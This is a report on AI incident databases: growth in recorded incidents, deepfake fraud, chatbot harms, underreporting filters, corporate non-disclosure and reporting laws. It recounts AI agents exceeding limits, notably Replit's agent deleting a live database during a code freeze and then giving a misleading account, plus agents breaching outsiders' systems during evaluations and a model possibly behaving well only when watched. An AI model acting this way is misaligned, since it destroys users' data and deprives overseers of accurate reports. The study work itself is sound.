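| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The AIID was adding incidents almost twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. Each batch mixes new events with old ones, so the faster pace does not mean that twice as many incidents were happening. In the two batches from February to July, 153 of the 257 incidents have dates in 2026, already more than the 149 for all of 2023. If the same proportion holds for the incident numbers assigned since August, the entries since February would include about 280 incidents from 2026, not counting any the editors entered in January.

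For comparison, the AIID's count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by the end of October, as Booth reported. The 2026 count is therefore probably ahead of where the 2025 count was at the same stage. The size of the lead won't be clear until the editors have worked through the late entries.

### What kinds of event account for the increase

The MIT tracker offers the most systematic breakdown. A language model reads the reports on each AIID incident and assigns the incident to one of seven risk domains, such as misinformation or discrimination, and to a narrower category within that domain. It also applies MIT's causal scheme and rates the severity of the harm. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the severity scale was necessary because the domains describe types of risk and don't record harms such as death or financial loss.

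The project has not fully settled how reliable the model is. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on one page that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but notes on another that a systematic validation study is unfinished. On both pages it advises readers to treat trends in the data as indicative. That seems right for broad changes, and it is a reason not to rely on small ones.

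According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. So did the share caused intentionally and the share caused by people rather than by an AI system. The share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Systems that generate images, video or voices have become far more common in the data since 2022 and now account for around half of reported incidents.

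By a rough estimate, systems that generate images, video or voices account for about two thirds of the increase between 2022 and 2025. The yearly total rose by 269, from 93 to 362, and around half of the 2025 incidents, or about 181, involved such systems. The AIID had very few deepfake incidents before 2023, so nearly all of these would be part of the increase. The true proportion could be somewhat lower, since "around half" is imprecise and the 2022 total included at least a few deepfakes.

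The number of incidents in a category can rise even as its share falls. If failures of capability had made up 40 percent of incidents in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025, their number would still have risen from about 60 to about 90, because the total more than doubled. The MIT data therefore show that malfunctions make up a smaller share of the incidents the AIID records, but not that AI systems are malfunctioning less often.

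The AIID's own groupings for 2026 are less formal but include exact numbers. Atherton sorted each batch by theme, and the table below combines a few of the smaller groups.

| Kind of event | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 | 19% |
| Political misinformation and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| False citations and other errors in formal documents and journalism | 10 | 19 | 11% |
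| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 9% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 | 8% |
| Policing, civil rights and decisions by institutions | 7 | 8 | 6% |
| Gambling, employment, pricing and profiling | 3 | 5 | 3% |
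| All incidents | 109 | 148 | 100% |

Fraud, political misinformation and sexual images make up 44 percent. Most of these cases involve synthetic media, so the figure is broadly consistent with MIT's. Atherton warns against using the size of each group to judge how often that harm occurs, because the sizes partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

### Deepfakes and fraud

Abraham and colleagues identified 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, about a quarter of the database at that time. The monthly number stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. Booth found that since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to driverless vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Before 2023, those three were among the systems that appeared most often in reports.

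In Booth's analysis of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly to cheat victims or spread disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind. Most of these cases from the last three years are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, according to the tracker.

In a typical case, an elderly person in Ontario lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. Each entry adds one to the total, though the scale varies enormously. Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese gang that prosecutors accuse of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. Incident 1478 concerns a family in Florida whom scammers approached with AI-generated pictures of their missing dog.

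In many of these cases, nobody knows which AI tool the criminals used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports name Meta, which owns both, but not the tools used in them. So it is hard to check how much AI contributed to incidents in the fastest-growing part of the database. The AIID marks this uncertainty in its titles with words such as "purported" and "reportedly".

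### Chatbots and mental health

Incidents in which people were harmed through conversations with an AI system also rose in 2025, according to Booth. They include cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which a chatbot appears to have reinforced a user's delusions. Two of the four incidents that Reuel described for 2024 involved Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In one, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and his family alleged in a lawsuit that it had encouraged him. In the other, a father discovered a chatbot that used the name and photograph of his daughter, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006.

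Chatbot cases are still a small part of the total, accounting for 20 of the 257 incidents that the AIID added from February to July 2026. They range from a user's grief when a customised ChatGPT "boyfriend" lost its memory of their conversations to shootings, stabbings and suicides in which someone had consulted a chatbot beforehand.

These incidents also tend to reach the database late. Of the 20, 13 happened before 2026 (12 in 2025 and one in 2024). That is 65 percent, compared with 39 percent of all 257 incidents. One likely reason is that private conversations become public only when a family finds them or a court case begins. Another is that Atherton went back over older reports of chatbot harms for the batch from May to July. The first count for 2025 therefore probably missed a larger share of chatbot cases than of other incidents, and the rise in this category was steeper than it first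 appeared.

### Vehicles and other machines

Driverless vehicles contributed almost nothing to the increase up to the end of 2024. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents involving them between July 2014 and February 2025, or about seven a year, and the monthly number barely changed between December 2020 and November 2024. Vehicle incidents attract more coverage than deepfakes, averaging 7.5 reports each compared with 3.8, so counting reports instead of incidents would roughly double the weight of vehicles relative to deepfakes.

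The 2026 figures show a different pattern, with incidents involving vehicles, robots and other physical systems rising from seven in one batch to 18 in the next. The second batch includes a Waymo robotaxi that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, another that floodwater swept away in San Antonio, and a humanoid robot that kicked a boy at a public demonstration in Xinjiang. This rise is harder to interpret because Atherton names driverless vehicles as one of the clusters that partly reflect the editors' research, and at least six of the 18 events happened before 2026.

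### Discrimination and misinformation

Discrimination was one of the main focuses of the early databases but has become less prominent. According to Booth, reports of it fell in 2025 while the total rose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative groups discrimination with toxic content, such as hate speech or sexual material. Within that group, the share of incidents involving unfair discrimination has fallen since 2020, and the share involving exposure to toxic content has risen.

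Cases of the older type continue to appear, sometimes years after the event. In 2026 the AIID added the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland had detained in 2021 after a facial-recognition lead. It also added the case of a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail for a fraud in North Dakota after what was apparently another false match. These entries are so few that a handful of late discoveries could change the trend for a given year.

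Misinformation has a less consistent trend. An earlier summary from the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed fraud and false or misleading information as categories whose shares had grown every year since 2022. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, and the current MIT summary no longer lists it among the growing categories. In the first half of 2026, political misinformation was again one of the AIID's largest groups, partly because of the war in Iran and the search in Kosovo.

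### Agents and cyberattacks

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are a recent addition to the record. Atherton noticed more agent incidents in the batch from February to April 2026, which contains seven cases of agents or coding tools going wrong in ordinary work. The earliest dates from late November 2025, when Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted everything on a user's drive while trying to clear a cache. In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted the database and backups of an online course provider, DataTalks.Club. Such cases can explain very little of the rise from 2023 to 2025, because most happened afterwards.

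Later entries are more serious, and some began as safety tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models reportedly broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In tests that the company Trajectory Labs ran in October (Incident 1828), its agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to take part in the first test. Because the agents in both cases reached outsiders' systems, the AIID's usual exclusion of tests did not apply, and both cases are clearly safety incidents in the narrow sense.

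The AIID's yearly totals barely show this change, because such cases are few compared with deepfake scams. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2 percent of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before a system's release, and 51 percent were intentional. The initiative has also classified very few incidents as cyberattacks.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a specialised collection, shows much faster growth in published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or probably did. It lists five for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Some are deepfake calls to company staff, which the AIID might group with fraud. The collection rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, strongly supported in 110 and suspected in 33.

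In all 27 of these attacks from 2024, AI only assisted human attackers. It carried out part or all of the attack itself in 13 of the 80 cases from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers, so the totals depend heavily on which attacks individual security firms and AI companies choose to disclose.

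## Why failures in production go unnoticed or unrecorded

A production failure is a malfunction or harmful output of an AI system in real use. It becomes a documented incident only when a public database lists it. Some production failures are too minor to qualify, such as a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on. Others do serious harm but are never listed, often because nobody notices the harm or suspects that an AI system caused it.

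### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harmful event to a database entry as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm is of a kind that someone can notice.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: a database picks up the report.
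6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

An event has to pass all six filters to be listed, so its chance of being listed is the product of the six pass rates, each measured among the events that passed the earlier filters. If half of the events passed each filter, the database would list about 16 of every 1,000 harmful failures, or 1.6 percent. Even if 80 percent passed each filter, it would list only 26 percent of them.

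These rates are illustrative, and the real ones surely differ from filter to filter. One narrow filter can exclude most events even if the others let most through. If 90 percent of events passed each of five filters and 1 percent passed the sixth, the database would list about 0.6 percent of all events. Improving a single filter also has a limited effect. In the example where half pass each filter, perfect disclosure would only double the share listed, to 3.1 percent.

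The scope filter differs from the others because a database is right to leave out events that do not fit its definition. Underreporting is the gap between the events that meet the definition and those the database lists, and it arises at the first five filters. The order of the filters can vary, and an event that fails one may pass it later, such as when a journalist works out years afterward that an algorithm was behind a known injustice. For example, the AIID added an entry in 2026 for a wrongful arrest in 2021.

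### Detection: errors that look like correct answers

When ordinary software crashes, the user usually sees that something is wrong. But a made-up figure from a language model looks like a correct one, and a scoring model that misjudges an applicant still returns a normal-looking score, so someone has to know the right answer to spot the error.

Once an AI system is in use, the confirmed correct answers needed to check its outputs tend to arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It gathers practitioners' experience and does not measure how many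 failures go unseen because correct answers are late, expensive or unavailable.

An organisation that can check answers may still not know what level of error is normal. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had set a baseline for performance, and said that organisations need thresholds at which a deviation triggers a review. Without them, a slow decline can go unnoticed, such as one that begins when the data a system receives drifts from the data its developers tested it on. Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so a user who repeats a request to check a strange answer may get a sensible one and forget the strange one.

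*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a hypothetical failure that a customer could easily miss. A customer-support agent looks up each customer's order history before giving advice. At busy times the order system rejects the request, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The reply is fluent and plausible, so the customer has no reason to think anything went wrong.

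User complaints reveal only some failures. Rao and colleagues report that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Users may also find reporting too much trouble or not know they can do it. Human reviewers cannot read everything a busy system produces, and comprehensive monitoring is expensive. Some researchers also worry that a model could behave well only when observed, which would make monitoring misleading.

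Slow harm is harder still to detect because there may be no single moment when something goes wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes how a companion chatbot can pass a safety check on every reply and still, over several weeks, leave a child emotionally dependent on it. A parent may notice a change in the child but have no particular date or message to report. Finding such effects requires extra logging and a much longer period of observation.

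### Attribution: harm that passes for an ordinary fault

People can notice harm without realising that AI contributed to it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an AI agent with remote access to its user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable. The user knew the agent had been working on the machine and said so publicly. A technician who saw only the broken computer would probably have diagnosed a failed update or a faulty disk.

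Modern AI systems make this confusion more likely because the model is only one component. An agent also depends on scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes information between the model, the user and the agent's tools. In the customer-support example, an engineer who investigated would find that the order system had reached its request limit, and could reasonably log a connection fault. That log entry would be accurate, but it would omit that the agent gave generic advice without telling the customer it had not seen the order history.

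Failures can also be recorded as human error. If a clerk approves a system's wrong recommendation, the file shows the clerk's decision. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues list this as an obstacle to monitoring because the employer does not know who is using which system. A chatbot's wrong figure would then look like the employee's mistake. Staff who suspect the AI may not know where to report the problem. One workshop participant was unsure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw.

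People sometimes dispute who is responsible for a failure even after it becomes public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 AIID incidents, discusses an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made significantly more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which implies that the fault might lie in how the hospital had set it up. Independent research brought the case to public attention. In a hospital that nobody studied, staff might have seen only a run of missed diagnoses and false alarms.

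### Recording: the logs an investigator would need

Establishing what an AI system did requires a record of its actions. Ezell and colleagues describe the records that companies that build and run AI agents would have to keep.

| Type of record | What it contains | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and other material the model received, its written reasoning, its responses and actions, outputs of the surrounding code, times and identifiers | Whether the trouble began with the user's request, a malicious instruction in outside material or the model's own error |
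| System documentation | Exact version and settings, training methods, a log of changes to the model and scaffolding | Whether a recent update introduced the problem, and how to recreate the event |
| Tool information | Each tool's version and permissions, the actions the agent attempted, the data and errors that came back | Whether a tool malfunctioned or the agent misused it |

Few organisations will have all of this in one place. Logs from a large system are often scattered across many machines and services, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to assemble them. When several agents work together, communication delays make it impossible to capture all their states at the same instant. Some facts may not appear in any log. For example, a log made up of screenshots from an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier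 session.

Companies also delete logs on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. If a harm took two months to notice, logs kept for 30 days would already be gone. Under a zero-retention agreement, there might be no record even the next day unless the customer had kept its own copy.

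Companies have a good reason to delete logs, which can contain medical questions, business secrets and other private material. Ezell and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that companies keep full logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation requires it. The initial period would be longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases or helps with financial decisions.

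An event can enter the databases without logs, because the AIID needs only one source that supports the essentials, and news reports rarely include logs. Missing logs matter most when AI's role is in doubt, because nobody can show that the system caused the harm. Even with full access, a developer may not be able to determine the cause. After an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

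### A failure that passed every filter

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application by describing it in everyday language to Replit's AI agent, which wrote the code. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

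The data loss was easy to detect because the database was empty, but its cause was less clear at first. According to PC Gamer, the agent's first message described the database as apparently empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. A less suspicious user might have taken this for a technical fault. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the data, and its reply confirmed that it had run commands without permission.

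However, an agent's own account is weak evidence. The same agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered manually. The platform's design was also partly to blame, because Replit was using a single database for previews, testing and live operation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, so a mistake during development could destroy real data. An engineer could fairly call the event a design fault, but it still passes the AIID's counterfactual test because the deletion would probably not have happened without the agent's commands.

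Lemkin had been documenting the experiment in public posts, so a record existed before anyone thought to investigate. He also had an audience, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. If the same event had happened inside a large company with legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet, it might well have gone undisclosed.

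The case then entered the databases through press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five reports, all from media outlets, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The entry does not name the language model behind the agent, which is one of the basic facts on Ezell and colleagues' list. The OECD's AIM also has an entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Its automatically generated explanation classes the event as an incident because of harm to property and business operations, and refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. The case would fit the definition even without that error, since he lost about 100 hours of work.

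Incident databases have since recorded similar cases. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent's mistake that caused a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform provider. In both cases, the data visibly disappeared. If an agent had instead changed one figure in every thousand records, the database would have looked intact, and the company might have relied on the wrong figures for months.

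### A failure that could stop at any of them

Mengesha and colleagues describe a contrasting hypothetical case in which a credit-scoring model, used in a country where English is not the main language, wrongly penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

Suppose a sound model would approve 600 of every 1,000 applicants from one of these districts, and this model approves 550. Of the 450 people it turns down, 400 would have been refused anyway. None of the 450 can tell whether they are among the 50 whom a sound model would have approved. The lender cannot easily tell either, because it learns which of its borrowers repay but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare districts while allowing for real differences in income and debt.

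An applicant who does suspect unfairness may blame a poor credit history, the bank's policy or a member of staff. The refusal letter might not mention a model. Even if someone blames the model, the lender can reply that people in those districts are riskier borrowers, and only a careful analysis could show otherwise.

The lender probably has a record of each decision, but the failure is a pattern across thousands of decisions that isn't recorded until someone calculates it. For that, an analyst would need the applicants' data, their postcodes and the version of the model that scored them. Once the lender has retired the model and deleted its old logs, it may be impossible to rerun the decisions to test them.

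If an analyst at the lender found the pattern, the finding would still have to become public. None of the people affected has lost enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and a small difference in approval rates isn't an obvious news story. If a local newspaper covered it, an AIID contributor who understood the language would have to find the article, or AIM's software would have to detect it.

Even at the last step, the case might not be counted as an incident. The AIID's 2026 guide classifies a statistical disparity alone as an issue rather than an incident, so a rigorous study of the whole district might not add to the incident count, while a report about one named applicant who lost a house purchase could. The OECD's broader definition might cover both.

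### Which failures the databases are likely to list

Mengesha and colleagues sort events into three groups by how likely the databases are to include them. They base the groups on their knowledge of how the databases work rather than on measured rates.

| Chance of being listed | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sudden, dramatic and new, plainly involving AI, with a vocal English-speaking victim or a regulator | A US chatbot's shocking reply goes viral and the company issues a statement; a driverless car is involved in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates |
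| Moderate | Detectable and on record, but hard to link to AI or slow to become public | Algorithmic bias that comes out in a lawsuit; a failure that appears only in academic research; a terrorism case that officials keep quiet |
| Low | Gradual and widely spread, affecting poor or remote communities, with little paperwork and good reasons for silence | The credit-scoring model |

The chances of passing each filter multiply, so a small advantage at each one can produce a very lopsided record. Suppose one kind of failure has an 80 percent chance of passing each filter and another has a 40 percent chance. The first is twice as likely to pass each filter and 64 times as likely to pass all six, so if both kinds were equally common, the database would list 64 of the first for every one of the second.

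Features that make an event easy to detect also tend to make it easy to document and report. A fatal crash is easy to detect, leaves a wreck and a police file, and attracts reporters. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has none of these features. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classified the harm to the individual child in 1,219 of its 1,331 incidents, because the reports on the other 112 gave too little detail. Sexualisation was the largest type, with 316 incidents, while compulsive use had 79 and desensitisation had none. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns against reading these counts as a ranking of how common the harms are, because dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event.

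Richards and colleagues point out that the media favour surprising or controversial events, so a type of failure may become less likely to be listed as it becomes more common. A chatbot inventing a legal precedent made news around the world the first time, but later cases may get little or no coverage. The interests of the people who submit reports also affect what is listed. The AIID has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the choices of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

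The bias by language and region is strongest at the capture filter. Richards and colleagues found that contributors send the AIID only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost exclusively from English-language sources. AIM searches news in many languages, which should reduce this bias, but it still misses events that no local outlet covered. Both collections will therefore make places look safer than they are if they have few reporters or if criticising the authorities there is dangerous. In 2026, the AIID added a cluster of political incidents from Kosovo after its editor searched the local press, which shows how much the record can depend on where an editor looks.

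## Why known failures are not disclosed

Few laws require companies to report harm they know their AI systems have caused, and companies have several reasons not to report it voluntarily. The most discussed is the fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit.

### The fear of creating evidence

McGregor argued in June 2026 that companies had not joined the network of databases he had hoped for because cataloguing an incident means writing down that their system harmed someone. Under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, a claimant must establish a harm to win damages. Product liability extends tort law to injuries from defective products, and US courts have begun to apply it to digital services. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction and ordered them to pay damages, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor sees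 the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI as part of the same trend.

The argument also concerns discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A detailed, honest account of what went wrong is the most useful document for preventing a repeat, but it is also the one that claimants' lawyers would most like to find. The organisation whose staff best understand a failure therefore has the most to lose if they write down their explanation.

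Companies still have to fix their products, so many collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These help companies find and fix problems without describing anything as a harm. They probably offer only partial legal protection, because a claimant can demand bug reports too. But a bug report that a chatbot handles conversations about self-harm badly is weaker evidence than a finding that this flaw contributed to a particular user's death. The bug report would also not meet the AIID's criteria for an incident.

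McGregor bases his argument on incentives and his experience advising researchers and governments. He gives no example of a company that stopped recording incidents on legal advice, though such a decision would leave little trace. The argument applies more to failures that only the company can prove. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer already knows about the loss and can sue without the company's analysis. But a lender whose scoring model treats some districts unfairly may be the only one able to show it, which gives the lender a reason not to investigate.

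### Reputation, customers and settlements

Fear of bad publicity can deter a company from disclosing a failure even when nobody is likely to sue. Direct evidence about AI companies is scarce, but research on corporate reporting supports the idea. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites studies in which managers delayed bad news or disclosed it selectively, and others suggesting that companies under-report cyberattacks. Companies also respond to public criticism. *Whose Risks Count?* cites an audit that published gaps in the error rates of commercial AI products, after which the companies narrowed those gaps.

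Disclosing a failure is sometimes better for a company's reputation than hiding it, especially if the news is likely to come out anyway. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself told the US government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

Many AI systems run inside other organisations, and a supplier that learns of a failure at a bank or hospital may have promised to keep the customer's business private. Some customers never tell the supplier about failures. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor how their products perform after sale, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this duty does not cover "sensitive operational data" held by law-enforcement users. A company that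 sells face-recognition software to the police may therefore never see the data that would reveal a false match. This exemption is evidence that confidentiality limits what suppliers learn. It is harder to establish how often contracts stop suppliers from reporting failures they do know about, because most such contracts are private.

When a company settles a lawsuit before trial, its internal documents may never become public evidence, and the agreement may be confidential. McGregor mentions Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide. The family's allegations were already public, but the settlement removed one way outsiders might have learned what the company knew. If a company settles a claim before anyone files a lawsuit, there may be no public record of it.

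*Whose Risks Count?* offers a little independent evidence on settlements. Among 1,901 incidents involving listed companies, it found seven after which the company dropped the relevant type of risk from its financial filings. Four of those removals followed settled lawsuits. But settlements can be very public. A US court approved Meta's $650 million settlement over facial recognition in Illinois, and eight months later Meta shut down the feature on Facebook.

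### Industries that report despite lawsuits

Airlines and drug companies also face lawsuits when people die, yet US authorities collect reports of aviation incidents and harmful drug reactions. Liability alone therefore cannot explain why AI companies report so little. A legal duty to report changes the incentives, because competitors must report too and companies that stay silent risk a penalty. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) cites aviation and medical devices as precedents for the national AI incident database that the Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for. CSET, which drew lessons from reporting systems in other industries, noted in March 2024 that the US had no concerted policy effort to monitor and document AI incidents.

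Cybersecurity is perhaps the closest comparison. A company that loses customers' data can expect lawsuits, but state laws still require it to give notice of the breach. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In 2018 the company formerly known as Yahoo agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a massive breach, one of several such cases that *Whose Risks Count?* cites. Chincholikar and Chawla warn against taking the comparison too far. Cyber incidents tend to have clearer boundaries than AI harms, and responsibility for an AI harm may be divided among the model's developer, the business using it and the platform hosting it.

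The design of a reporting system also affects how much people report. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on incentives and on whether people could report confidentially or without punishment. This supports McGregor's view that fear suppresses reporting, but suggests that governments can counter this effect.

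McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could well make products safer, but it would add little to the public record. An engineer might receive an instruction to show a helpline number sooner, with no mention of the case that prompted it. Involving lawyers would not hide everything, however, because American law generally protects confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts.

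In his view, governments should begin with AI security incidents, since they have long coordinated data on software vulnerabilities, and companies and the public accept that this is useful. US policy moved in this direction in October 2026. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and other stages. But a system limited to security would miss most of the harms in the AIID, such as deepfake scams and political misinformation.

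His last proposal is a blameless culture like aviation's, in which the first occurrence of a failure is a chance to learn and not a reason for punishment. This is hard to combine with compensation for victims. If a law barred claimants from using anything a company had reported, an injured person could lose the best evidence available. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court but leave the logs and other records open to discovery. The right rule depends on the reporting system's policy goal, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists as one of seven design dimensions. Companies' names can stay secret if the goal is to help engineers learn, but not if it is to hold companies to account.

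### What the law requires companies to report

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on AI incident reporting, and the US Congress is considering several bills. The table covers the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Public access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish | Applies since August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
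| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Confidential | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
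| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | No duty to publish reports | Takes effect in 2027 |
| US bill H.R. 9333 | Anyone who chooses to, through a federal programme | None | Undecided | Not law |

Article 73 has the broadest scope of the measures already passed. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The time limits in the table start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission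 immediately. AI medical devices, and systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, need an Article 73 report only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment, education and policing. A lender's discriminatory scoring model could therefore lead to a report if someone noticed the discrimination. General-purpose chatbots and deepfake tools are not on the list as such, so Article 73 would not cover many of the harms behind the recent rise in documented incidents.

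For now, Article 73 has little practical effect. The AI Omnibus, a law published in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Article 73 itself was not postponed, but until those rules apply, hardly any company can have a clear duty to report under it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance on Article 73 and had still not issued a final version in the summer of 2026. Only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The Commission wants its guidance to fit with the OECD's reporting framework, which could eventually make official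 reports easier to compare with AIM's entries.

Article 55 already applies, but to far fewer companies, namely providers of general-purpose models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies, and officials must keep the information confidential (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a reporting form in November 2025 and stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That partly answers McGregor's concern, although a claimant could presumably still use the underlying facts.

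People outside government may be unable to count these reports, so even full compliance might add no entries to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

The state laws are narrower still. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. They would normally not cover a wrongful arrest after a false face match or one user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised summaries, but the first isn't due until 2027, so there is no official total yet to compare with the databases. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required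 companies to report AI incidents specifically.

Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes it as a voluntary programme, run by NIST in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency, to collect and track AI vulnerabilities and failures. The bill also supports common definitions and a national database. McGregor welcomed it for starting with definitions and voluntary reports. The House Science Committee (2026) also published a substitute text, dated two days after the bill's introduction, that seems more tentative. Under that text, NIST would seek to convene companies, researchers and other groups "to consider the development of a process" for voluntary reporting.

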